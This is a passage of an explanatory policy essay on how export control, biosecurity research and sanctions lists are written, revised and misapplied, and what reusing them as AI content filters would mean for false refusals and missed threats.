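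Brockmann also reports a common complaint that the group is slow to deal with new technology, partly because it meets at most twice a year and needs consensus. He adds that it has agreed on list changes more consistently than similar export control groups, and that technology can be hard to define while it is still changing. For such cases, members also have "catch-all" controls, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it suspects that the buyer wants it for a weapon. Like the chemical weapons treaty, these controls cover more than named items. Brockmann wants the group to explain the limits of lists more openly and to give more attention to these other controls.

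### From the group's list to US law

A new entry takes legal effect in the United States only when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adds it to the Commerce Control List, the main US export control list for dual-use items. The list covers much more than chemistry and biology.

The United States took at least 13 months to follow the Australia Group in listing neosaxitoxin, a relative of a better-known shellfish poison. The toxin was on the group's list by 21 November 2023 and reached the Commerce Control List on 23 December 2024, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). Such delays are not unusual. Understandings that the group reached in June 2015 appeared in a US rule a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security (2016)). The bureau's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022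 Virtual Meetings* (2023) covered decisions that were between six and 14 months old.

Removals have to go through the same process. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, describes the bureau as relatively inactive in 2025 and early 2026, which is when the group removed the mouse virus. A developer that copies a national list may therefore be using an old version of an international one.

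The public has less influence over export controls than over the select agent list. The neosaxitoxin rule took effect on the day it was published. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments, although the bureau sometimes asks for comments anyway. A company refused a licence can appeal to a senior Commerce official, but it can't use that procedure to challenge the listing itself. Anyone may write to the bureau and ask it to change a rule.

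An item on an export control list can still be exported. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023), for example, removed one set of controls on certain pathogens and toxins when the destination is an Australia Group country. A filter that copies only the item's name drops these conditions and turns a licence requirement that applies in some cases into a blanket ban.

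### Why published information is exempt

Unlike the select agent rules, the Commerce Control List covers some information. Its entries include "technology", which roughly means the specific know-how needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Emailing such know-how to a colleague abroad can require a licence.

But the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the list, don't apply to published information. Information counts as published when it is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on, such as in a library, in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. The regulations also exclude ordinary university teaching, the contents of patents and the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists are free to publish. If a student asks how the Ebola vaccine works, a teacher could email the answer to almost any country without a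 licence.

This exemption is important for chatbots because much of their information comes from public text. A developer that blocked all discussion of the items named on the Commerce Control List would mainly restrict information that the law deliberately leaves uncontrolled.

There is a reasonable argument for being stricter than the law. The exemption treats published information as equally available to everyone, but a beginner may be unable to find or understand the relevant papers. A model can collect scattered facts, put them in order and answer follow-up questions, which could help a would-be attacker more than the papers themselves do. This is a reason to refuse that kind of help, but a topic's presence on an export list is poor evidence that a particular answer would provide it.

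### Where the lists disagree

The Australia Group's current list of human and animal pathogens and toxins has 103 entries. The US select agent list has 57, not counting plant diseases. The totals are only roughly comparable because the two lists define some entries differently, but that doesn't explain the whole gap.

The Australia Group lists seven hantaviruses, a type of virus that people mostly catch from rodents. The US health department's part of the select agent list had none as of August 2026, according to *HHS select agents and toxins* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. The agriculture department's part had none either in the combined list that the Federal Select Agent Program published in January 2025.

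This was a deliberate choice. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2020), the notice that began the last review, asked whether to add four hantaviruses. The case for adding them looked strong because about 36% of people in the United States with hantavirus lung disease had died, no vaccines or drugs were approved, and small doses infected laboratory animals. One of the four, Andes virus, can also spread between people.

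Only four people commented on the idea, and three opposed it. Those three argued that the viruses are very hard to grow, that the infectious dose for humans is probably much higher than the animal figures suggest, and that infections are rare even where infected rodents live close to people. One warned that new rules would take up laboratory space and slow down work on vaccines. CDC accepted the scientific points and proposed in 2024 to leave the viruses off the list. All nine people who commented on that proposal agreed, although eight gave no reasons, according to the final rule in the Federal Register.

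The Australia Group's reasons for including hantaviruses are not public, so outsiders cannot compare the two arguments. The history of the entries is on record. The Commerce Control List already covered some hantaviruses under the name of a disease. In November 2010 the Australia Group used its silence procedure to approve a clearer version, and the Bureau of Industry and Security then replaced two disease names with ten named viruses. An American laboratory can therefore hold a hantavirus without registering it as a select agent but may need a licence to send it abroad.

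Hantaviruses are not the only difference:

| | Australia Group list | US select agent list |
|---|---|---|
| Seven hantaviruses | Yes | No |
| Three *Brucella* species | Yes | Removed in January 2025 |
| African horse sickness virus | Yes | Removed in January 2025 |
| Neosaxitoxin | Yes | No, though saxitoxin is |
| A close relative of the anthrax bacterium (*Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*) | On a separate "warning list" only | Yes, in Tier 1 |

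The last row is the most surprising. The United States puts this bacterium in Tier 1, the group of agents that need the tightest security, while the Australia Group puts it on a warning list with the tetanus bacterium, which it calls "ubiquitous". A developer would miss this Tier 1 agent by using only the Australia Group's main list, and every hantavirus by using only the select agent list.

Combining the lists would close these gaps, and there is a precedent. By 2007, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, the Commerce Control List had an entry for certain select agents that were on no Australia Group list. But a combined list would also keep anything that either body has been slow to remove, so it would still include *Brucella*.

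Like the select agent rules, the Australia Group's lists have exceptions. The pathogen controls don't apply to vaccines that are licensed or authorised for clinical trials. The controls on botulinum toxin don't cover approved medical products, so a clinic's supply for treating patients is exempt.

### Use in AI systems

*ChemCrow* (2023) describes the clearest documented use of these lists in AI, in a research system that connects a language model to chemistry software. One of the system's safety tools looks up a chemical's registry number in the treaty's three schedules and in the Australia Group's list of chemical ingredients. If it finds a match, the system stops work immediately.

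The design is simple, and because the lists are public, a chemist whose request is blocked can check why. It suits a system that plans laboratory work better than it would suit a general chatbot, because somebody may be about to make or order the chemical, which is closer to what the lists were meant to control.

The check also has the weaknesses of the lists. As described, it treats a nerve agent and a bulk industrial chemical alike, and it ignores amount and purpose. It would stop a chemist doing permitted work with a Schedule 3 chemical, although the treaty might not require the chemist's factory to file a declaration. It would also let through a toxic chemical that is on neither list.

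Another tool in the same system writes a safety summary of a chemical, covering handling, general hazards, environmental risks and whether the substance is a known controlled chemical. This is a milder use of a listing, to inform the user, and is closer to the role listings have in export law.

In one documented use from 2026, the *BioTIER* testing benchmark labels agents that are on the Australia Group's list. The group's members also discussed AI at their June 2026 meeting and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement. The statement doesn't mention filters built from the group's lists.

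## Lists of research and hacking techniques

The lists described so far mostly name things a person can own, such as viruses or chemicals. Some official lists name activities instead. These are harder to apply because someone has to predict what an experiment will produce or judge what a program is for.

Two such lists have long histories, one covering biology experiments and the other hacking tools. Both are relevant to AI filters because at least one test of model refusals uses terms from the biology list, and Anthropic blocks certain hacking topics as well as biology.

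### From the Fink report to the 2012 policy

In 2004 the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist who chaired the committee. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon.

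The categories describe experiments without naming any organism. The committee wanted other scientists to review such experiments beforehand rather than ban them, because some are valuable. A vaccine maker, for example, needs to know whether a virus could evolve to escape the vaccine. An AI filter that refused requests in these categories would omit the review, which was the committee's main recommendation.

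The government acted on the idea after a controversy over bird flu. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the controversy began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a form of the virus that could pass between mammals. The first government-wide policy, in March 2012, combined a list of 15 agents and toxins with a list of seven experimental effects, most of them close to the Fink categories. A project counted as "dual use research of concern" only if it involved one of the 15 agents or toxins, could be "reasonably anticipated" to have one of the seven effects, and might yield results that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for finding and reviewing these projects.

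Requiring both an agent and an effect kept the number of reviews down. It excluded routine work on dangerous microbes and drug-resistance work on mild ones. For a filter, this combination raises precision and lowers recall. The lower recall became apparent in October 2014, when the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Those two coronaviruses weren't among the 15 agents. In 2017 the government added separate guidance for "potential pandemic pathogens", which it defined by how easily they spread and how much harm they do.

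### The wider list of 2024

In May 2024 the White House science office merged these policies into one, to take effect a year later. The new policy was meant to answer criticism that the earlier rules were too vague, according to *US funders to tighten oversight of controversial 'gain of function' research* (Kozlov, 2024). ("Gain of function" research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is routine, but in politics the phrase usually refers to making pathogens more dangerous.) *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

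The policy had two categories. Category 1 kept the 2012 design but replaced its 15 agents with all select agents, the microbes in the highest risk group of NIH's safety guidelines, and many from the group below. The government's checklist had about 90 entries. Category 2 covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic and experiments that would make them more likely to cause one.

The checklist drew on other lists, which did not always cover the same agents. It included hantaviruses through NIH's risk groups, although they were not select agents. *Brucella* was covered both as a select agent and through a risk group, so the policy would still have applied to it after its later removal from the select agent list.

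Policies like this one, which was never a law, bind researchers through the terms of their federal grants and generally do not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

### Who decides what is "reasonably anticipated"

The 2024 policy's central test was whether an outcome is reasonably anticipated. According to NDSU's *USG DURC/PEPP Definitions*, a university guide, the policy defined this as an outcome that people with relevant expertise would generally expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need high confidence, but the test excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

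The researcher applied the test first, followed by a review committee at the university. According to another university's guide, MUSC's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)/Institutional Review Entity (IRE)*, the institution, the funding agency or both then assessed whether the research was of concern.

A screening form published by COGR, an association of research universities, has separate questions on whether a project involves a listed agent and whether it might have a listed effect. A "yes" to either question sends the project to the committee. The policy required both, so at this first stage the form lets a listed agent alone trigger review, as a plain list of agents would.

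*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports what people who had to apply the policy thought of it. In October 2024, the researchers gathered 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days in Reno, Nevada. "How on earth are you defining 'reasonably'?" one participant asked. The policy's definition depended on whether a likelihood was trivial, but two experts can agree that an outcome has a 5% chance and still disagree about whether 5% is trivial. One participant suggested borrowing the graded confidence levels that intelligence agencies use. Others asked for worked cases showing which past studies had caused concern and why.

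The workshop is good evidence that specialists were confused, but not that they would have made bad decisions, because the policy had not yet taken effect. Some of the confusion was avoidable. One participant worried that the rule on changing which hosts a microbe infects would cover "every one of the E. coli on campus", but Category 1 did not apply to ordinary *E. coli* because it was not on the checklist. Since someone at a specialist workshop missed this, a busy laboratory head could make the same mistake.

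Participants also saw why the drafters had avoided precise definitions. Science changes, and one participant said a strict list may suggest that "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay". Wolinetz (2024) similarly argued to a Senate committee that oversight has to be flexible because policy seldom moves as fast as science. Participants found no way to have both flexibility and clear limits.

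### The 2025 order and the rules at the end of 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. The replacement took more than 14 months.

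In the meantime, the order's own definition applied. A notice quoted by the University of Maine defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" as research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. Experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the wording vague and overly broad. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH told researchers in June that it was terminating or suspending projects that met the definition.

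*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the US government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. These pauses look like false positives, though a fair count would need the details of each project.

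The United States Government (2026) describes its new policy, dated 20 July 2026, as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy has no list of agents. It withholds federal money from research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are again close to the Fink categories, but they also include recreating an extinct agent. If a project only might lead to one of these outcomes, a new federal board has to review it first.

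| | 2012 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 | About 90 entries, plus potential pandemic pathogens | Any biological agent |
| Main test | "Reasonably anticipated" | The same, with a definition | "Substantial risk" for a ban; a possible outcome for review |
| Result | Review and a plan to reduce the risk | Review and a plan to reduce the risk | No federal funding, or review |

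The definition of a biological agent covers any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food or equipment, which would include bread mould. The agent list used to narrow this scope. Narrowing it now depends almost entirely on the test of serious harm to society, which is also broad. Serious harm can include trade losses in farming and the release of hazardous information.

The 2026 policy also keeps the old test under a new name, defining "has the potential" in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated". It doesn't define "substantial risk", although the ban depends on it. At one point it doubles the uncertainty by telling researchers to halt any work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential" dangerous research.

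Researchers still apply the test first, but must now attest to the result in writing. A committee of at least five experts at their institution then weighs the risks and benefits of anything doubtful, and the funding agency checks the answers. The federal board may audit up to a quarter of the projects declared harmless. Reporting harmless work only takes time, but a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy provides no appeal against the board's advice. These rules give cautious researchers good reason to over-report or choose another topic.

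Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). In 2025 he cautiously supported the executive order. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the latest policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". His doubts carry particular weight because he has long wanted tighter controls. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the latest policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology also objects to its broad categories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

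Agencies were supposed to write guidance by mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects stay paused until that guidance and the federal board exist. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks such rules, still listed the projects as paused.

The policy covers funding for laboratory work. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the government will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. A developer that turned the seven outcomes into a blocklist would therefore refuse to help with some work the government is still willing to fund.

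### The export control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Like the Australia Group, it works by consensus, and each member writes its own law. In December 2013 its members agreed to control exports of tools connected with "intrusion software" because companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

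The definition classified a program as intrusion software by what it does. The program had to be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that it carried out outside instructions. The control covered the systems and software used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology", or know-how, for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

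The drafters excluded several types of program to allow for legitimate uses, including debuggers, which programmers use to find faults. But an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a security flaw, works the same way whether it is used by a criminal or by a researcher showing the manufacturer that the flaw is real.

On 20 May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put the control into American law. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The proposal said openly that it covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks in search of weaknesses, and unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. In practice, the wording caught these legitimate activities:

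- selling or sharing penetration-testing tools across borders;
- sending a foreign manufacturer a working exploit, or the know-how behind it, to show that its product has a flaw;
- exchanging the same kind of detail with foreign colleagues during an attack, when hours matter;
- discussing it inside one company with staff abroad, or with foreign staff in the United States.

Published information was exempt, as it is elsewhere in US export law, so a researcher could post an exploit on a public website without a licence but might need one to send it privately to the company that could fix the flaw. This was perverse because good security practice is to tell the company first and the public later.

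The bureau invited comments until 20 July 2015 and received more than 250, many from companies and researchers who defend networks. Google warned it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The bureau soon said it would not proceed with the rule as written. In 2016 the United States asked the other members to drop the control on know-how.

The members did not agree that year. In December 2017 they kept the control but exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it) or "cyber incident response" (sharing information about an attack with those dealing with it). They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded certain tools that only deliver software updates. The American delegation had included security specialists,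 among them Katie Moussouris, who had run programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws.

The United States published its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022. The rule keeps the 2017 exemptions and adds a licence exception that lets companies export most of these tools to most places. The exception does not cover exports to certain governments, or cases where the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

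### Why one error was easier to correct

In both fields, the people who had to work under the rules were the first to notice problems with the wording. Defensive security researchers saw that the Wassenaar text described their ordinary work, and biosafety officers could not tell which experiments the 2024 policy covered.

Correcting the Wassenaar text took four years, and the United States took another four to put the corrected version into law. The first version never applied to American researchers because the Bureau of Industry and Security had published it only as a proposal. The European Union had already adopted that wording at the end of 2014 and kept it for about four years. European security research continued, which suggests that licensing officials often interpreted the wording sensibly. An AI filter trained on the same wording might apply it more literally and far more often.

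The biology wording has not yet been corrected in a comparable way. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" was introduced in 2012, defined in 2024 and dropped as a label in 2026, but it is still unsettled how likely an outcome must be to qualify.

Several things help explain the difference. The critics of the intrusion control included large companies with lawyers, and they could point to particular activities the rule would stop. Exempting those activities left the rest of the control in place. Critics of the biology policies object that nobody can tell where the boundary lies, and exempting one activity does not settle that. Biologists who depend on federal grants also have less bargaining power than Google. Public comment seems to have helped in both cases, since the 2024 biology policy was narrower than the proposal before it.

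### Do techniques track danger better than names?

Supporters of technique lists argue that danger comes from what people do. The 2012 policy's list of 15 names left out the two coronaviruses that worried the government two years later, which supports their argument. A list of outcomes can cover organisms that nobody has made, such as the "mirror organisms" in the 2026 policy. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and some scientists fear they could threaten all natural life. A list of outcomes also would not block a student who asks how the Ebola vaccine works, because the question is not about making anything more dangerous.

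The argument holds for recall (how much misuse a list catches) but is much weaker on precision (how much of what it catches is misuse), because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Someone testing a new antibiotic has to study resistance to it, and someone reporting a software flaw may have to show that it can be exploited. The paused tuberculosis projects suggest that a broad description can also cover legitimate research.

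Describing hacking more carefully was not enough to fix the intrusion control. The most important exemptions depended on who would receive the information and why. A company's security team can usually establish both, but a chatbot often can't check what a user tells it. A developer that blocks techniques therefore needs some way to learn about the user, such as trusted access, or it will refuse many defenders. Combining techniques with a list of names, as the 2012 policy did, would reduce those refusals, but the filter would then miss anything not on the list.

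## Sanctions and terrorist lists

A sanctions list restricts dealings with the people and organisations it names. Sanctions lists have more developed appeals processes than organism lists because those named can go to court. But these appeals are meant for people on the list, so they do little for someone whom a filter mistakes for a listed person, and nothing for someone who only wanted to ask about one.

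### How the US Treasury lists someone

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American list, the Specially Designated Nationals List. Most listings rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and issues an order describing whom OFAC may list, such as people who fund a terrorist group. OFAC then collects evidence about particular people and adds their names. A separate law with similar effects can apply to drug traffickers. A listing freezes the person's property in the United States and bars anyone from dealing in it, as the D.C. Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court in Washington, explained in a drug case.

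The person usually gets no warning, since that would give them time to move the money. The president may use the 1977 Act "without providing notice or an opportunity to be heard", according to *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc*, a court ruling about an Islamic charity (Investigative Project on Terrorism copy).

OFAC can list someone who hasn't been convicted of a crime or even charged with one. If they sue, the court asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the listing, which means roughly enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. Criminal courts and most civil courts require more proof than that. The D.C. Circuit called its review "highly deferential" in its ruling on a man named Joumaa, which FindLaw has published.

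Some of the evidence may be classified, and the government can show it to the judge alone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) reviewed the classified record in private in one case and upheld the listings. The State Department has a separate list of foreign terrorist organisations, and the D.C. Circuit (2001) observed that a group on that list "never has any access" to the classified evidence.

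A man's challenge to his listing failed in August 2026. According to Law.co's case summary, *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026), the court found it constitutionally adequate to give him the unclassified parts of his file and the judge the whole file. The unclassified parts included the main accusation, that he was involved in oil sales benefiting part of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. He therefore knew what he had to answer, unlike someone whose main accusation is secret.

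### Getting off the Treasury's list

A listed person can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the original basis was insufficient, that circumstances have changed or, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), that it was a case of mistaken identity. Petitioners used to email OFAC, but it opened an online portal on 29 June 2026, according to Troutman's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026). Petitioners can also use the portal to request a "courtesy document" containing some of the unclassified information behind the listing, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Launches New Portal for Requesting Removal from a Sanctions List* (2026).

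OFAC must respond in writing to requests for removal from its sanctions lists. In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated an earlier ruling that a listed person may ask for removal "as many times as he likes". However, Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) describes new guidance under which anyone who has been turned down must present new arguments or evidence when asking again.

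OFAC says the ultimate goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, and it removes some people from its lists every year. Unlike the select agent list, sanctions lists have a publicly stated way to get off them. A listed person can stop the conduct that led to the listing and try to prove they have stopped. Morgan Lewis adds that promises of reform generally work best alongside evidence that the conduct has ended or is unlikely to recur.

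Listed people can find it difficult to prove that they should be removed. Joumaa petitioned OFAC for removal in 2016, insisting that he did not launder money, and OFAC refused. He sued, and the appeals court required him to show that the reason for his listing "was never true or is no longer true", even though the government can withhold part of its evidence.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council has several sanctions lists. The one for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State grew out of a 1999 resolution against the Taliban. A committee of all 15 Council members runs it. Any UN member can propose a name by arguing that the person is associated with one of the groups, and the name goes on the list if no committee member objects. As in the United States, no conviction is needed, and the proposing country can keep some of its evidence confidential. All UN members must then freeze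 the person's assets and refuse them entry.

At first, a listed person had no independent body to appeal to. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets to comply. He challenged the freeze in the EU's courts and lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it had almost no power to review a Security Council decision.

In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled in Kadi's favour. It held that an EU law must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision, though it claimed no power over the UN itself. The EU had told him nothing about the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and no court could check the case. The judges gave the EU three months to fix this. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze. He sued again and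 won in 2010. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that result, requiring at least one of the stated reasons to have a solid factual basis.

These rulings put pressure on the Security Council, because European governments had to obey both the UN and their own courts, and a listing that failed in court could leave a gap in the sanctions. In December 2009, 15 months after Kadi's first victory, the Council created an Ombudsperson to receive petitions from people on the Al-Qaida list. Several governments had also been asking for fairer procedures, but Kadi's case made the consequences of refusing much clearer.

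The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the petitioner and reports to the committee on whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and one committee member could block a removal. Since a 2011 resolution, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them sends the question to the full Council. Kadi petitioned through this process, and the committee removed him in October 2012, after 11 years.

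The Ombudsperson is not a court, and governments can decline to share secret evidence with it. People on most other UN lists can't use the office at all. One of them was Khalaf al-Dulimi, an Iraqi on the list for Saddam Hussein's former government. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated his right to a court hearing by enforcing the listing without meaningful review. Like Kadi, he had to bring his case against a body that applied the list, because no court had authority over the UN body that wrote it.

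### TransUnion's terrorist alerts

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in the United States to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on "a terrorist list". Ramirez was not on any list, so neither a petition to OFAC nor the Ombudsperson could have helped him.

The alert came from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies. *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling, explains how the alert came about. Lenders can face harsh fines for dealing with someone on OFAC's list, so in 2002 TransUnion began selling them a screening service. A contractor's software compared each consumer's first and last names with the names on the list and treated similar spellings as matches, so "Cortez" would match "Cortes".

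The software matched Ramirez, who was born in 1976, with one person born in 1951 and another born in the 1960s. The report printed the dates, so anyone reading it could see that they didn't match. For tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion required at least one detail besides the name to match, such as an address or date of birth. It relied on names alone only for the sanctions list, where a mistake meant labelling somebody a possible terrorist.

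TransUnion had already received two warnings. Sandra Cortez, who also had trouble buying a car, sued in 2005 and won, and in 2010 another appeals court suggested checking dates of birth. That October, officials at OFAC, the agency that kept the list, objected in a letter to TransUnion that a product without basic checks "can create more confusion than clarity and cause harm to innocent consumers", but the alerts continued.

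TransUnion tightened the match to identical names, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%, but it had no data showing that any of its alerts had ever been correct. If 0.5% is the share of people wrongly flagged, a million checks would produce 5,000 false alerts, and possibly no true ones, because hardly anyone on the sanctions list applies for a car loan in the United States.

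Ramirez called the Treasury to get the alert removed, and it sent him to TransUnion. TransUnion's staff told him repeatedly that his report had no alert. The company then mailed him a copy of the report with the alert left out. A day later it mailed a separate letter that called him a "potential match" but did not explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday abroad. TransUnion removed the alert after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

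A listed person can more easily identify the problem. OFAC's *What to Include in Your Delisting Petition* tells petitioners to give the name as it appears on the list and the entry's identification number. Ramirez had no entry, and the error was in the matching, which only TransUnion and its contractor could correct.

### Why most of the people flagged recovered nothing

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had wrongly flagged, including himself. The group included only people who had asked for their credit reports and received the same kind of letter between January and July 2011, so the total number flagged since 2002 must be higher. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible, and a jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken this and two other rules. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory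 damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million altogether. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, which brought the total down to about $40 million.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that most of the group had no right to sue in federal court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a person suing must have suffered a concrete harm, and that a violation of the law is not enough by itself (Howe, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*).

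| Group | People | Could they sue over inaccurate alerts? |
|---|---|---|
| TransUnion sent their reports to a business during the period | 1,853 | Yes |
| The alert stayed in TransUnion's own files during the period | 6,332 | No |

The other two claims were about the confusing letters. Only Ramirez could pursue them, because nobody had shown that the others had opened theirs.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberal justices, objected that Congress had given each consumer these rights and that courts had long let people sue over violations of such rights. The majority's reasoning has some appeal, since a false label that nobody reads does less damage than one that stops someone from buying a car. But the difference between the two groups was mostly luck, because TransUnion had used the same careless method on everyone, and whether a person could sue depended on whether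 a lender happened to ask for their report in those seven months.

The parties settled for $9 million. The Northern District of California's first order approving the deal, *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), allowed lawyers to request up to half. The 6,332 got another chance at payment if they could show that a business had received their alert, but only 305 filed claims and 147 of those were valid, according to the court's final order that December. About $2,200 each was due to 1,939 people, and roughly three-quarters of the original group got nothing.

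### Terrorist lists on social media

Social media companies reuse terrorist lists to decide which posts to remove. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of "hashes", or digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's fingerprint so the others can find copies. In 2017 the companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which now runs the database.

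The companies didn't agree on what terrorism was, so they started with material from groups on the UN's sanctions lists. This spared them from writing their own definition, but it left the same gaps as the UN's terrorist list, which governments had built around Al-Qaida, the Islamic State and their allies. In March 2019 a white supremacist who belonged to no listed group killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. The forum responded with a procedure for sharing fingerprints of footage from such attacks, and in 2021 it widened the database again to cover attackers' manifestos and some other material.

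Each company still decides for itself what to do about a match, which limits the damage from a bad entry. But outsiders can't easily find bad entries, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the image or video shows.

Facebook's owner, Meta, also keeps its own list for its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. The list is partly based on US government designations, but Meta adds other names and doesn't publish it. In October 2021 the news site The Intercept published a leaked version with more than 4,000 entries.

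The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, has objected to this secrecy since its first rulings. In January 2021 it considered a post that Facebook had removed for including a quotation attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. The user had meant the post as a criticism of Donald Trump's presidency. The board told Facebook to restore the post and recommended publishing the list, or at least some examples. The company declined to publish the list, saying this could endanger its staff and help the groups get around its rules.

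A case from July 2021 shows how a filter can misapply a name even when the company has a sensible rule. Instagram, which Meta also owns, had removed a post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. The company had internal guidance from 2017 that allowed people to discuss the conditions of his imprisonment, but lost it when it moved to a new review system in 2018. Nobody noticed for three years, and users could not have pointed out the mistake because the guidance was never public.

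In March 2024 the board examined Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", which often means "martyr" but has other meanings. Meta had treated the word as praise whenever someone applied it to a person on its list, and this led to more removals than any other word or phrase. The board recommended removing such posts only if they also contained signs of violence or broke another rule, and in July Meta largely agreed. The board also wanted regular checks for entries that no longer belonged on the list, and yearly figures for entries added and removed.

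In all three cases, the person's name was on the list for a defensible reason, but the company responded wrongly when somebody else mentioned the name.

### Serving a listed person and discussing one

A chatbot may deal with a listed person as a user or as a subject of conversation, and the law treats these very differently.

US companies generally may not provide services to people on OFAC's sanctions list. An AI developer that screens its customers against the list does roughly what a bank does, and can get the same false matches. The ban also covers harmless requests, so a listed person can't have an account even to ask for recipes.

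Telling an ordinary user who Öcalan is does not involve dealing with him, so sanctions law gives a developer no reason to refuse. Congress also exempted informational materials, such as books and films, from the president's emergency powers over trade in 1988, and broadened the exemption in 1994. An American publisher can therefore sell an existing book in a country under sanctions.

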